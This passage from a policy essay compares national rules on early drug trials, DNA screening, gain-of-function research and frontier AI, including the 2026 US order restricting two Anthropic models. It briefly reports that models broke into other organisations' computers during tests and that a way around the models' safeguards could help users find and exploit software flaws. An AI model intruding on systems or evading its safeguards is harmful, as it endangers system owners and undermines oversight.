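Governments are competing openly for Phase 1 trials, a much more ordinary kind of research. These trials give a new drug to people for the first time, usually in a small group, mainly to find out whether it is safe. They pose no existential risk, because the danger falls almost entirely on the volunteers, but they show how one government's rules can put pressure on another's.

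The US Department of Health and Human Services reports in *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) that China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021. By 2024 researchers were registering more than 7,100 trials of all kinds a year in China, 39 per cent of the world total. Australia, which has one of the highest numbers of trials per person, allows some trials to proceed once the organisers have notified the regulator. A trial there can start less than 70 days after the organisers submit its final plan.

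Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares clinical trial timelines of about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China, which has announced plans to go faster still. According to HHS, the American figure is the average time between a company's request for a preliminary meeting with the FDA and its formal application to begin a trial. The company spends much of that time preparing data, some of which the FDA does not require. The application takes effect 30 days after it arrives, a wait HHS describes as comparable to those in China and Australia. Ethical review and contract negotiations can then take up to another 13 months.

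So the American disadvantage comes partly from unclear requirements and slow paperwork, and only partly from higher safety standards. China has also spent heavily on its laboratories and hospitals, and would probably have gained ground even if its rules had matched the American ones. HHS acknowledges that Chinese researchers can start their own trials of some advanced treatments, including gene and stem cell therapies, with less formality, and that this weakens oversight and quality control to some extent.

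None of these figures measures how many trials left the United States. Many of China's 7,100 trials presumably test Chinese drugs on Chinese patients and would never have taken place in America. HHS also chose figures that support the case for its own reforms. The evidence of a link between the two countries is stronger for money than for trials. Companies around the world spent more than $137 billion in 2025 on licences for drugs and other products under development in China, and HHS worries that American investors are paying to build up a rival industry.

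The United States responded on 22 June 2026 with Operation TrialBlazer, a programme covering several health agencies. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) describes it as a reaction to early research moving to countries including China. The government's published plan, it notes, stresses making the United States a more attractive location, so the programme is openly a form of regulatory competition.

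The FDA intends to tell companies more clearly what data they need before a first trial in humans, and to accept less in some cases. For example, a company may not have to prove that its drug stays stable for longer than the trial lasts, or may be able to test it for toxicity in one animal species instead of two. The agency believes such changes could save 6 to 12 months. It also plans a pilot scheme in which approved institutions help prepare and check companies' applications, while the FDA examines the material as it comes in. These institutions can include contract research organisations, which drug companies pay to run trials and which therefore have an interest in trials starting.

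BioCentury's *Where TrialBlazer puts FDA ahead* (2026) finds that the American plans are ahead of Chinese practice in several areas, including guidance to companies, but that China is still faster where officials review an application while researchers prepare the trial. Australia and the United Kingdom are also developing ways to run review and preparation in parallel.

HHS says that it will not compromise safety, and it may be right. Dropping a test that protects nobody is an improvement, and a government may not do it without pressure from competition. But the same pressure would also push a government to drop tests that do protect people, and it is hard to tell in advance which tests those are. The rate of serious injuries in early trials over the next few years would be better evidence about safety than anything in the plan.

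### When competition lowers standards

A simple game shows when this pressure becomes harmful. Suppose two countries, A and B, compete to host 100 trials, each worth 1 to the host. Strict rules prevent all injuries, while injuries under loose rules reduce the host's gain to 0.8 per trial. If both countries have the same rules, they get 50 trials each. If only one has loose rules, it attracts 80. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

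| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 50, 50 | 20, 64 |
| **A loose** | 64, 20 | 40, 40 |

Each country does better with loose rules whatever the other chooses, so both choose loose rules and get 40 each, when strict rules in both would have given them 50 each. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that racing states face, but here the players are regulators.

The result depends on how easily trials move. If a country that loosens its rules while its rival stays strict attracts only 55 of the 100 trials, it gets 44, which is less than the 50 it gets when both are strict. If its rival has already loosened, it gets 45 by staying strict and 40 by loosening too. Both countries therefore keep their strict rules, even though a country would lose some trials if it were the only strict one.

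That protection disappears when the harm falls on other countries. Suppose the host suffers only 5 per cent of the damage from loose rules, or 0.01 per trial, and people elsewhere suffer the remaining 0.19. If the host alone loosens its rules and attracts 55 trials, it gets 54.5, compared with 50 if both countries stay strict. If its rival has already loosened, the host gets 49.5 by following and 45 by staying strict. Both countries therefore loosen, although hardly any research moves and the damage to the rest of the world is 19.

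When an early drug trial goes wrong, the host country bears most of the harm, because the volunteers are usually its own residents and their injuries would embarrass its government. Research that could start a pandemic puts most of the risk on other countries. A finding that few scientists relocate is therefore less reassuring for dangerous research than for ordinary medicine, since a government that bears little of the risk may lower its standards to attract even a few laboratories.

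The game leaves out reasons to be strict that are unrelated to the number of trials. Companies may prefer a regulator whose approval doctors trust, and voters may punish a government for an accident even if most of the victims are foreign.

### Products that cross the border

A strict country can still protect itself from foreign products that must pass a review before anyone there can use them. A drug first tested in China, for example, cannot go on sale in America until the FDA approves it. HHS cites a projection that, if current trends continue, drugs developed by Chinese companies will make up 35 per cent of FDA approvals by 2040. Each would have to meet American standards to be approved, however quickly its first trial began.

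Synthetic DNA is harder to control. Biologists order it from specialist manufacturers, who ship it to them. To reduce the chance of supplying someone who wants to cause harm, a manufacturer can compare each order with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

The reach of a screening rule depends on whom it binds. If a government requires its own manufacturers to screen, the rule also covers their exports, so it protects people in countries with no rule, but it does not cover imported DNA. If a government attaches the requirement to research grants, the rule can cover purchases from foreign manufacturers, but only those made by grant recipients. A rule on imports could cover everyone in the country if officials could confirm that the foreign manufacturer had screened the order.

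Screening also costs the manufacturer money and brings the honest customer almost no benefit, since it mostly protects people who are not part of the sale. If only one country requires it, that country's companies are at a disadvantage. If screening adds 5 per cent to the price, a laboratory with a tight budget has an innocent reason to buy elsewhere. A common standard would remove that reason, and manufacturers who already screen would have a commercial interest in supporting one.

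An open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, crosses borders without inspection. A company that keeps a model on its own computers and offers it over the internet can refuse a request, ban a user or withdraw the model, but no company can recall parameters it has published. A government could forbid its citizens to download the parameters, but it would have to monitor a great deal of internet traffic to enforce the ban, and citizens of other countries would still have them.

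In the example of the 100 experiments, leakage rose one experiment at a time, but publishing a model once makes its capability available everywhere. The rules of the most permissive country with a capable developer therefore determine which capabilities are available in all the others, as in the unilateralist's curse. Strict rules elsewhere affect only how models are built and sold there.

Strict rules can still give defenders time to prepare if open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Suppose open models lag by nine months, and every developer of closed models blocks requests for help with a certain kind of weapon. Defenders then have about nine months, from when the first closed model can give that help until an open one can, to develop vaccines, detectors or better security. If the lag shrinks to three months, so does the time to prepare. If the closed developers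 slow down but the open ones do not, the lag shrinks without any change in the law on open models.

Researchers can estimate how far open AI models lag behind closed ones by noting when the best closed model reached a certain score on a test and when an open model first equalled it. A single figure can mislead because the lag can differ between skills. An open model that is three months behind at mathematics might be a year behind at practical biology, or level with the leader. For a government worried about biological weapons, only the lag in the relevant skills matters.

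### When strict rules travel abroad

Strict countries can also influence practices in looser ones. If a large market requires a high standard, foreign companies may adopt it everywhere, because making one version of a product is often cheaper than making two. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect, because the European Union often sets rules that companies follow far beyond Europe.

Suppose a company sells in a strict market and a loose one. Meeting the strict standard in the loose market too would cost $3 million a year, while running a separate version built to the looser standard would cost $8 million, so the company will sell the strict version in both. If new technology cuts the cost of a separate version to $1 million, the company will split its products, and customers in the loose market will lose the protection. Splitting is sometimes easy with software, since a company can switch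 off a feature for users in one country. It is harder when the rule covers how the company trained an AI model, because training a second one could be very expensive.

The FDA has this kind of influence over medical research abroad. It cannot stop a trial in Shanghai, but a company that hopes to sell its drug in America needs data the agency will accept. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* reports that the agency is tightening its approach to foreign trial sites while trying to bring early research back to the United States. The country is thus loosening some requirements to attract trials while using access to its market to hold foreign trials to a higher standard.

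Owners of essential technology can also restrict its use abroad through licences. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing. It told Undark that its written licences for CRISPR technologies prohibit any use to modify the human germline, which would make changes that children inherit. A company that signed such a licence and then moved its laboratory to Próspera would still be bound by the prohibition. To enforce it, the institute would have to discover the breach and find a court willing to act. Universities and government agencies do not need a written licence for internal research.

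These measures work only if the other party wants something, such as customers, approval or a licence. They would do little to restrain a military laboratory that sells nothing, or a developer who gives a model away and has no business in the strict country. Commercial research is the easiest kind to move to a looser jurisdiction, but it is also the easiest for a strict country with many customers to control from abroad, so such a country has more power over it than the threat of relocation suggests.

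## Dangerous pathogen research under different national rules

Restricting market access does little to control scientists who have nothing to sell. The United States has relied heavily on its grants to control research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In July 2026, after fifteen years of argument and several sets of rules, it announced that it would no longer fund the most dangerous of this research anywhere in the world.

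### From the bird flu papers to the 2025 order

The argument began in 2011 over whether journals should publish the results after teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts how Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen fellow US government advisers first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. That proved unworkable, and months later they met to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Whichever they chose, the viruses already existed and an accident was still possible.

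To prevent that risk, someone has to review an experiment before it starts. The US government adopted a policy on dual-use research of concern in 2012, gave universities and other institutions duties under it in 2014, and issued guidance in 2017 on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The agencies that funded the research also reviewed it, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. An agency that has already chosen a project for its scientific merit has some reason to find its risks acceptable.

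In May 2024 the White House announced a single policy to replace existing ones. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a report from the journal Science reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, attributed the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded experiments in Wuhan. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that the policy would replace a short list of dangerous pathogens with broad categories and also cover threats to crops and livestock.

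The rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. In *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations*, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, had attacked draft rules of this kind as a threat to American competitiveness and to the country's ability to prevent and treat infections. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised the assessment of other experts, who considered the existing limits "insufficient to ensure safety and security" and expected the 2024 policy to provide strong oversight. Both complaints could be justified, since the same system can regulate a few experiments too loosely while delaying hundreds of others too long.

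The National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to apply the 2024 policy from 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an order that paused dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write new rules, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. That deadline passed on 2 September 2025. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later.

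In the meantime, NIH had to decide which projects to stop, and in June 2025 it used a short definition, quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), that covered research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. According to 虎嗅网, 40 projects were on hold by the end of the year, and about half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Some antibody studies also stopped.

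Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter oversight, gave the order cautious support. Several other experts warned that its vague wording could curtail low-risk studies with large potential benefits, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. The tuberculosis projects suggest that their concern was reasonable.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government now applies a two-part test. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

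- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting useful immune responses to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs and other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
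- creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

Many ordinary experiments produce one of these outcomes. For example, growing drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises produces the third. Whether the ban applies therefore depends mostly on the second part of the test, and the official examples set a low threshold for it. They include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. A plant fungus that closed an export market could qualify without infecting anyone, so the policy covers far more than risks of extinction or even of a pandemic.

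The definitions give no numerical probabilities. An experiment has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would give that outcome a "non-trivial likelihood", but an outcome they consider technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Reviewers could therefore approve the wrong experiments. Suppose one project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a flu virus that spreads between people, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the virus would then escape and kill 5 million. The expected toll is five deaths. Another project has a 50% chance of producing a resistant bacterium, with the same chance of escape, and an outbreak would kill 1,000 people. Its expected toll is half a death. Reviewers might dismiss the first outcome as highly unlikely and stop only the second project, although the first would cause ten times as many deaths on average.

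Lipsitch thinks the possible ways of applying the new U.S. policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a comment reproduced in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. Clear criteria would help scientists predict decisions, though someone would still have to estimate the risk.

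The ban also leaves room for judgment. A footnote tells officials to weigh the harm a project could do against its potential contribution to vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures. If that weighing helps determine whether research meets the definition, two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same experiment because they disagree about its benefits.

### Who decides

The scientist in charge makes the first judgment. Anyone applying for a federal grant in the life sciences must state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If so, the scientist and a committee at the university or company assess the project's risks and benefits and plan how to keep it within the rules.

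A new independent body serving every funding agency then reviews the plan. Its members come from fields including microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can give it information. Its task is to make sure that the research will not be dangerous gain-of-function research, and the plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to ensure this. The body should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days. Officials stress that the plan is "not a plan on how to allow" the prohibited work.

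One body for the whole government should reduce the unilateralist's curse within the United States, because one sympathetic agency is no longer enough for a risky project to go ahead. But the body sees only the projects that somebody flags. It may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which scientists deny that their work falls under the policy. Even if auditors recognised every false statement they read, they would miss at least three out of four. Funding agencies must also review the statements for projects they are considering, so the audit is a second check.

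A violation can cost a scientist or institution its current funding and up to five years of federal life sciences grants. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* also warns of potential liability under the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining government money with false statements. Scientists who unexpectedly find themselves doing prohibited research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

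The head of an agency can request a decision within 30 days for research whose potential benefits exceed its risks, after consulting the president's science office and national security adviser. The research must also respond directly to a declared emergency or be "critical to national security". It is unclear whether this route could approve research that the policy otherwise prohibits. The ban has no stated exception, but ordinary reviews do not require officials to show that benefits exceed risks, which suggests that the 30-day route may be meant for more dangerous work.

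The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes essays on risky research for the group Biosafety Now, welcomes the faster route because nobody can write rules for every emergency. A research race would also put the most pressure on reviewers when they use this route. The policy does not define "critical to national security", so an official who fears a rival's biological weapons programme might sincerely apply the phrase to experiments the policy was meant to stop. The review body must publish an annual report but can leave out information that might compromise national security. Foreign governments would know that the United States could approve such work quickly, but would struggle to find out whether it had.

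### Designing a pathogen without making it

The policy exempts most purely computational research. Scientists can use federal money to develop biological models and software, and to design new agents, unless a foreign person or institution "of concern" takes part. The policy applies once they propose to make an agent that would or might meet the definition.

Designing a virus on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a ban on such work could obstruct the design of vaccines and drugs. But a computer file can cross a border more easily than a virus can. An American team could legally design a dangerous virus and publish its sequence, and a laboratory with private or foreign funding could then build it. Critics of the horsepox paper were likewise worried that one team would supply knowledge that another would misuse.

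The White House science office will convene a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no other job and no stated power to stop a project, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls it an oversight body.

### The same experiment with different funders

Suppose a team wants to make a bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals, and everyone agrees that this is dangerous gain-of-function research. The table shows how the July policy would treat the research.

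| Who pays, and where the work happens | What the US policy does |
|---|---|
| US government, in the United States | Prohibits the funding |
| US government, in a foreign laboratory | Prohibits the funding |
| Private donor, at an American university with federal life sciences grants | Requires the university to report the work each year and encourages it to stop |
| Private company in the United States that receives no federal money | Encourages equivalent oversight, and warns that failure may affect future federal funding |
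| Foreign government, in its own laboratory | Encourages it to stop |

Only the first two rows contain a ban. Separate US regulations on certain dangerous agents and on exports still apply. A ban on all such research by American organisations would need a new law, which a working group is to explore along with other measures. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the group's work as yet to come in its summary of the policy on 17 November.

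Unlike the old list of pathogens, the new definition would probably cover the synthesis of an extinct virus, as in the horsepox experiment. But a ban on federal funding would still not have stopped that experiment, because the team was Canadian and had a private sponsor.

The law of the host country decides whether the experiment in the last row is legal. A country with a territorial law like Australia's might approve an experiment that the United States would refuse to fund, yet regulate private laboratories that the American ban does not cover. Ranking national rules on a single scale from loose to strict is therefore misleading, because the government with the strictest funding rules may have less control over private research than one that funds more freely.

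The US health department has asked other countries to join it in ending dangerous gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, told Europeans it was their turn. He thinks they have discussed mirror life seriously but said little about research that enhances existing microbes, despite two decades of warnings. An appeal like this could persuade governments that share the American assessment of the risk, but it gives others no new reason to stop, since they can already see that the United States has stopped.

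### Wuhan and research abroad

In the American-funded studies in Wuhan, researchers manipulated bat viruses distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. The origin of the pandemic is disputed, and experiments on distant relatives of the virus cannot settle it. Some people suspect that scientists engineered the virus, while others think the evidence points to transmission from wild or farmed animals.

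The grants raised an oversight problem whichever explanation is right. An American agency can attach safety conditions to its money, but a foreign laboratory remains under its own government's jurisdiction, and American inspectors have no automatic right to enter it. If the laboratory breaks the conditions, the agency can stop paying but cannot order an end to the experiments.

*NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explains that the 2024 policy responded by barring federal funds for its two categories of regulated research in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. The 2026 version extends the ban to all life sciences research in a country of concern, and to such research anywhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Even a harmless study of rice genetics would lose its funding.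 Officials cite economic and national security as well as public health, so the rule is partly a product of rivalry. For research in other countries, agencies must check that the laboratory meets American safety standards.

A funder that ends a grant also loses the influence that came with it. Suppose a foreign laboratory has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year when it follows American grant conditions. Without the grant, it drops the conditions and each experiment becomes twice as risky, but it can afford only half as many, so the annual risk stays at 0.1 per cent. If the laboratory's own government replaces the lost money, the annual risk doubles. If nobody replaces it and the programme closes, the risk disappears. Whether withdrawal makes people safer depends on what the laboratory does next, which the former funder may no longer be able to observe.

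The July policy does not name the countries of concern. The director of national intelligence and three government departments were to draw up a list of entities of concern within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. A Jones Day summary dated 17 November refers only to the July text, which is weak evidence that the list had not yet appeared. A separate list of biotechnology companies of concern under the BIOSECURE Act is due by 18 December, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

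The policy sets two deadlines for agencies' guidance, which may apply to different documents. One passage gives departments 180 days to issue it, until 16 January 2027, while another gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies, both use the 120-day figure. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October.

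The projects NIH has paused cannot resume until the guidance and the review body are in place, even if they turn out to comply. Every delay therefore extends a temporary ban that covers more research than the permanent one.

### How much safer the ban could make people

The benefit of stopping an experiment depends on how likely it was to cause a pandemic. Scientific American cited a preliminary estimate that a laboratory studying transmissible, virulent flu has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of accidentally causing a pandemic each year. If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of at least one accidental pandemic would be between 1 and 9.5 per cent.

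Suppose the US government funds six of the ten programmes, and an accidental pandemic would kill 5 million people. With all ten running, the expected toll is 5,000 to 50,000 deaths a year. A ban that closes the six US-funded programmes reduces it to between 2,000 and 20,000. Most of the people this protects live outside the United States, as most of the world's population does. A country can therefore considerably reduce the risk to the world by stopping alone, even though it cannot protect its own citizens from the four programmes that continue.

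If three of the six programmes then restart abroad in laboratories twice as risky, total risk returns to its original level. If the new laboratories are as safe as the original ones, half the benefit remains.

This arithmetic counts all ten laboratories as equally risky and leaves out deliberate misuse of the results. It also applies only to dangerous flu. About half of the paused projects were on tuberculosis, and a tuberculosis accident would be very unlikely to spread as quickly as a flu pandemic. For those projects, the gain in safety is probably much smaller, but research delays could harm patients just as much.

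NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has compared the new approach to the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. In a newspaper article that Wain-Hobson quotes, he says Enrico Fermi began only after calculating that there was no chance of blowing up the city. The comparison makes the review of pathogens sound more exact than it is. Fermi could calculate the risk from physical theory, but no equation gives the probability that a technician will make a mistake or that an altered virus will spread among people. The policy requires a risk-benefit assessment but sets no acceptable level of risk.

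### The case that the ban weakens preparedness

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the prohibited categories of research are so broad that stopping this work will impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, says in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding "undermines our primary defense".

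None of them estimates how many lives the research would save. In the example of the six flu laboratories, it would have to save more than 3,000 to 30,000 lives a year to outweigh the accidents. The benefits would come mainly during pandemics, so if one occurs every 30 years, the research would need to save between 90,000 and 900,000 lives each time. The lower figure is conceivable if the work led to an earlier vaccine or gave a few months' warning. Accepting the higher one would require much stronger evidence than ASM or Salehi offers.

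Wain-Hobson dismisses ASM's complaint as "nonsense" because the seven categories resemble those in a 2004 report on research of concern. But the categories could still be too broad for a ban, even if they aren't new. Scientists may accept that experiments on drug resistance should be reviewed and still object if the government refuses to fund them.

Segal's alternative has some official support. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed biosafety rules that would cover all biohazards, whereas the existing guidelines focus on genetic engineering. The proposed rules would also reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Better laboratories make accidents less likely in any experiment, but they don't stop people from misusing published results, so they cannot fully replace limits on the most dangerous work.

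In the same article, the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. One answer is that agencies were reviewing projects they wanted to fund. An independent body addresses that conflict of interest without a ban, so someone could support the review body and still oppose the list of prohibited outcomes.

Gronvall believes the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general, which Wain-Hobson finds absurd because NIH has every reason to want good research. But the rules could discourage research even without that intention. Suppose a university receives $100 million a year in federal life sciences funding and is considering a borderline project worth $2 million. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that officials will later find a violation and exclude it from that funding for five years. The expected loss is $5 million, more than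 the project is worth, so the university turns the project down even though it thinks the work is almost certainly allowed. Clearer definitions or penalties proportionate to the project would reduce the expected loss.

### Whether the work will move

Critics of strict American rules often add that other countries will take the lead. Gronvall, for example, warned about competitiveness before the 2024 policy. ASM and Salehi predict damage to American preparedness, but they name no laboratory that has moved abroad. The current pauses began only in 2025, and a scientist who wants to move must first find a post, a secure laboratory and permission to work with the pathogen.

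American stem cell scientists worked around those funding limits with help from private donors, state governments and foreign colleagues. Flu researchers would find this harder. Many scientists share the public's doubts about the most dangerous experiments, and a donor who pays for one risks being blamed for a pandemic. NIH is also the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so few other sources could replace its money. These are reasons to expect less relocation than in stem cell research, at least for work that only universities want to do.

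A foreign government with a military interest in enhanced pathogens could already pay for the work and would not need to recruit Americans to continue it. If its programme grew after 2026, outsiders might never learn whether the American ban had encouraged the growth or its officials had planned to expand anyway.

For open research, economists could repeat Furman and colleagues' stem cell comparison, using related work that the policy still allows as the comparison group. A fall in American papers on the prohibited experiments, with no change abroad, would suggest that the ban had reduced the total. A matching rise abroad would suggest that the work had moved there, particularly if the same scientists' names appeared on the papers. But there are perhaps only a few dozen relevant projects, so a handful of papers could change the result. Scientists who feared a five-year exclusion might also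 abandon the permitted work used for comparison.

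## Frontier AI under different national rules

The United States controls dangerous pathogen research mainly by withholding grants. But companies build frontier AI with private money, so a government that wants to restrain them has to regulate them directly. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 apply when a company releases a model or sells access to it. Few cover the work done before then, even though models broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026.

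### What binds a developer in each place

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. They must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also cover risks that arise during development. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company that never offers a model in Europe can train it without following these rules.

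In the United States, states have acted on AI regulation while Congress has not, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The last requirement matters because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

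China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exclude companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public. Britain has no law specific to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models that developers choose to share, but cannot block a release.

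| Rule | Does it reach work before release? | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, if the company will offer the model in Europe | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law | Partly, through reports on internal use | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
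| New York's RAISE Act | Partly, through a required safety plan | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| US export controls | Only where foreign nationals would gain access | Commerce and Justice Departments | 20 years in prison for wilful violations, plus fines |
| China's interim measures | No | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
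| United Kingdom | No frontier AI law | Nobody | None |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, while the largest Californian fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of turnover. California's law therefore relies heavily on publicity and on employees who report problems. The thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall under the European duties but not the Californian ones.

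None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model, so the company decides whether the training is safe enough to start and whether to stop it.

### The order that shut down two models

The US government can still act quickly against a single company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could allow users to find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models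 for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

In a letter on 26 June, the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, but by the end of August Anthropic was again providing it to customers.

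The order's legal basis is uncertain. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the order may cover "potential access" to answers the models have not yet produced, although the department has said such access does not count as a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

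A government that hosts a developer can thus withdraw a closed model worldwide, but not an open-weight one. The order also shows that the timing of release controls has little to do with when the danger arises. It cut off customers, but Anthropic could keep training new models, apart from any work its foreign staff could no longer do.

### China in American arguments against regulation

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed a much milder measure. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Classified tests will determine which models the order covers, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

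An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, also voluntary. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). He made a similar point at the start of the order he eventually signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

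Other evidence suggests a different cause. Fortune (2026) attributed the reversal to lobbying by technology billionaires. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, all spoke to Trump between the evening before and the morning of the planned ceremony. According to The Washington Times (2026), companies feared that a longer review would delay their products or stop them sharing models with allied countries for testing. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

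Both explanations could be true, since the callers may have persuaded Trump by talking about China. But delaying an American product can also help another American company. A developer with an American rival two months behind could lose first place in its home market while waiting 90 days for a government review, regardless of what happens in China. The episode is good evidence that company leaders tried to influence the order and that Trump found rivalry with China a convincing reason to give, but weak evidence that Chinese progress made the change necessary.

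The administration's policy on computer chips also fits badly with its stated worry that a short safety review would make the US lose its lead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments. A government worried about its lead had a stronger reason to withhold the chips, though one could defend the sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

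### The attempts to override state law

Federal politicians have also cited the rivalry when trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces these attempts up to a March 2026 legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

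Some of the pressure targeted modest bills, such as Utah's HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, a Republican, plans to reintroduce it.

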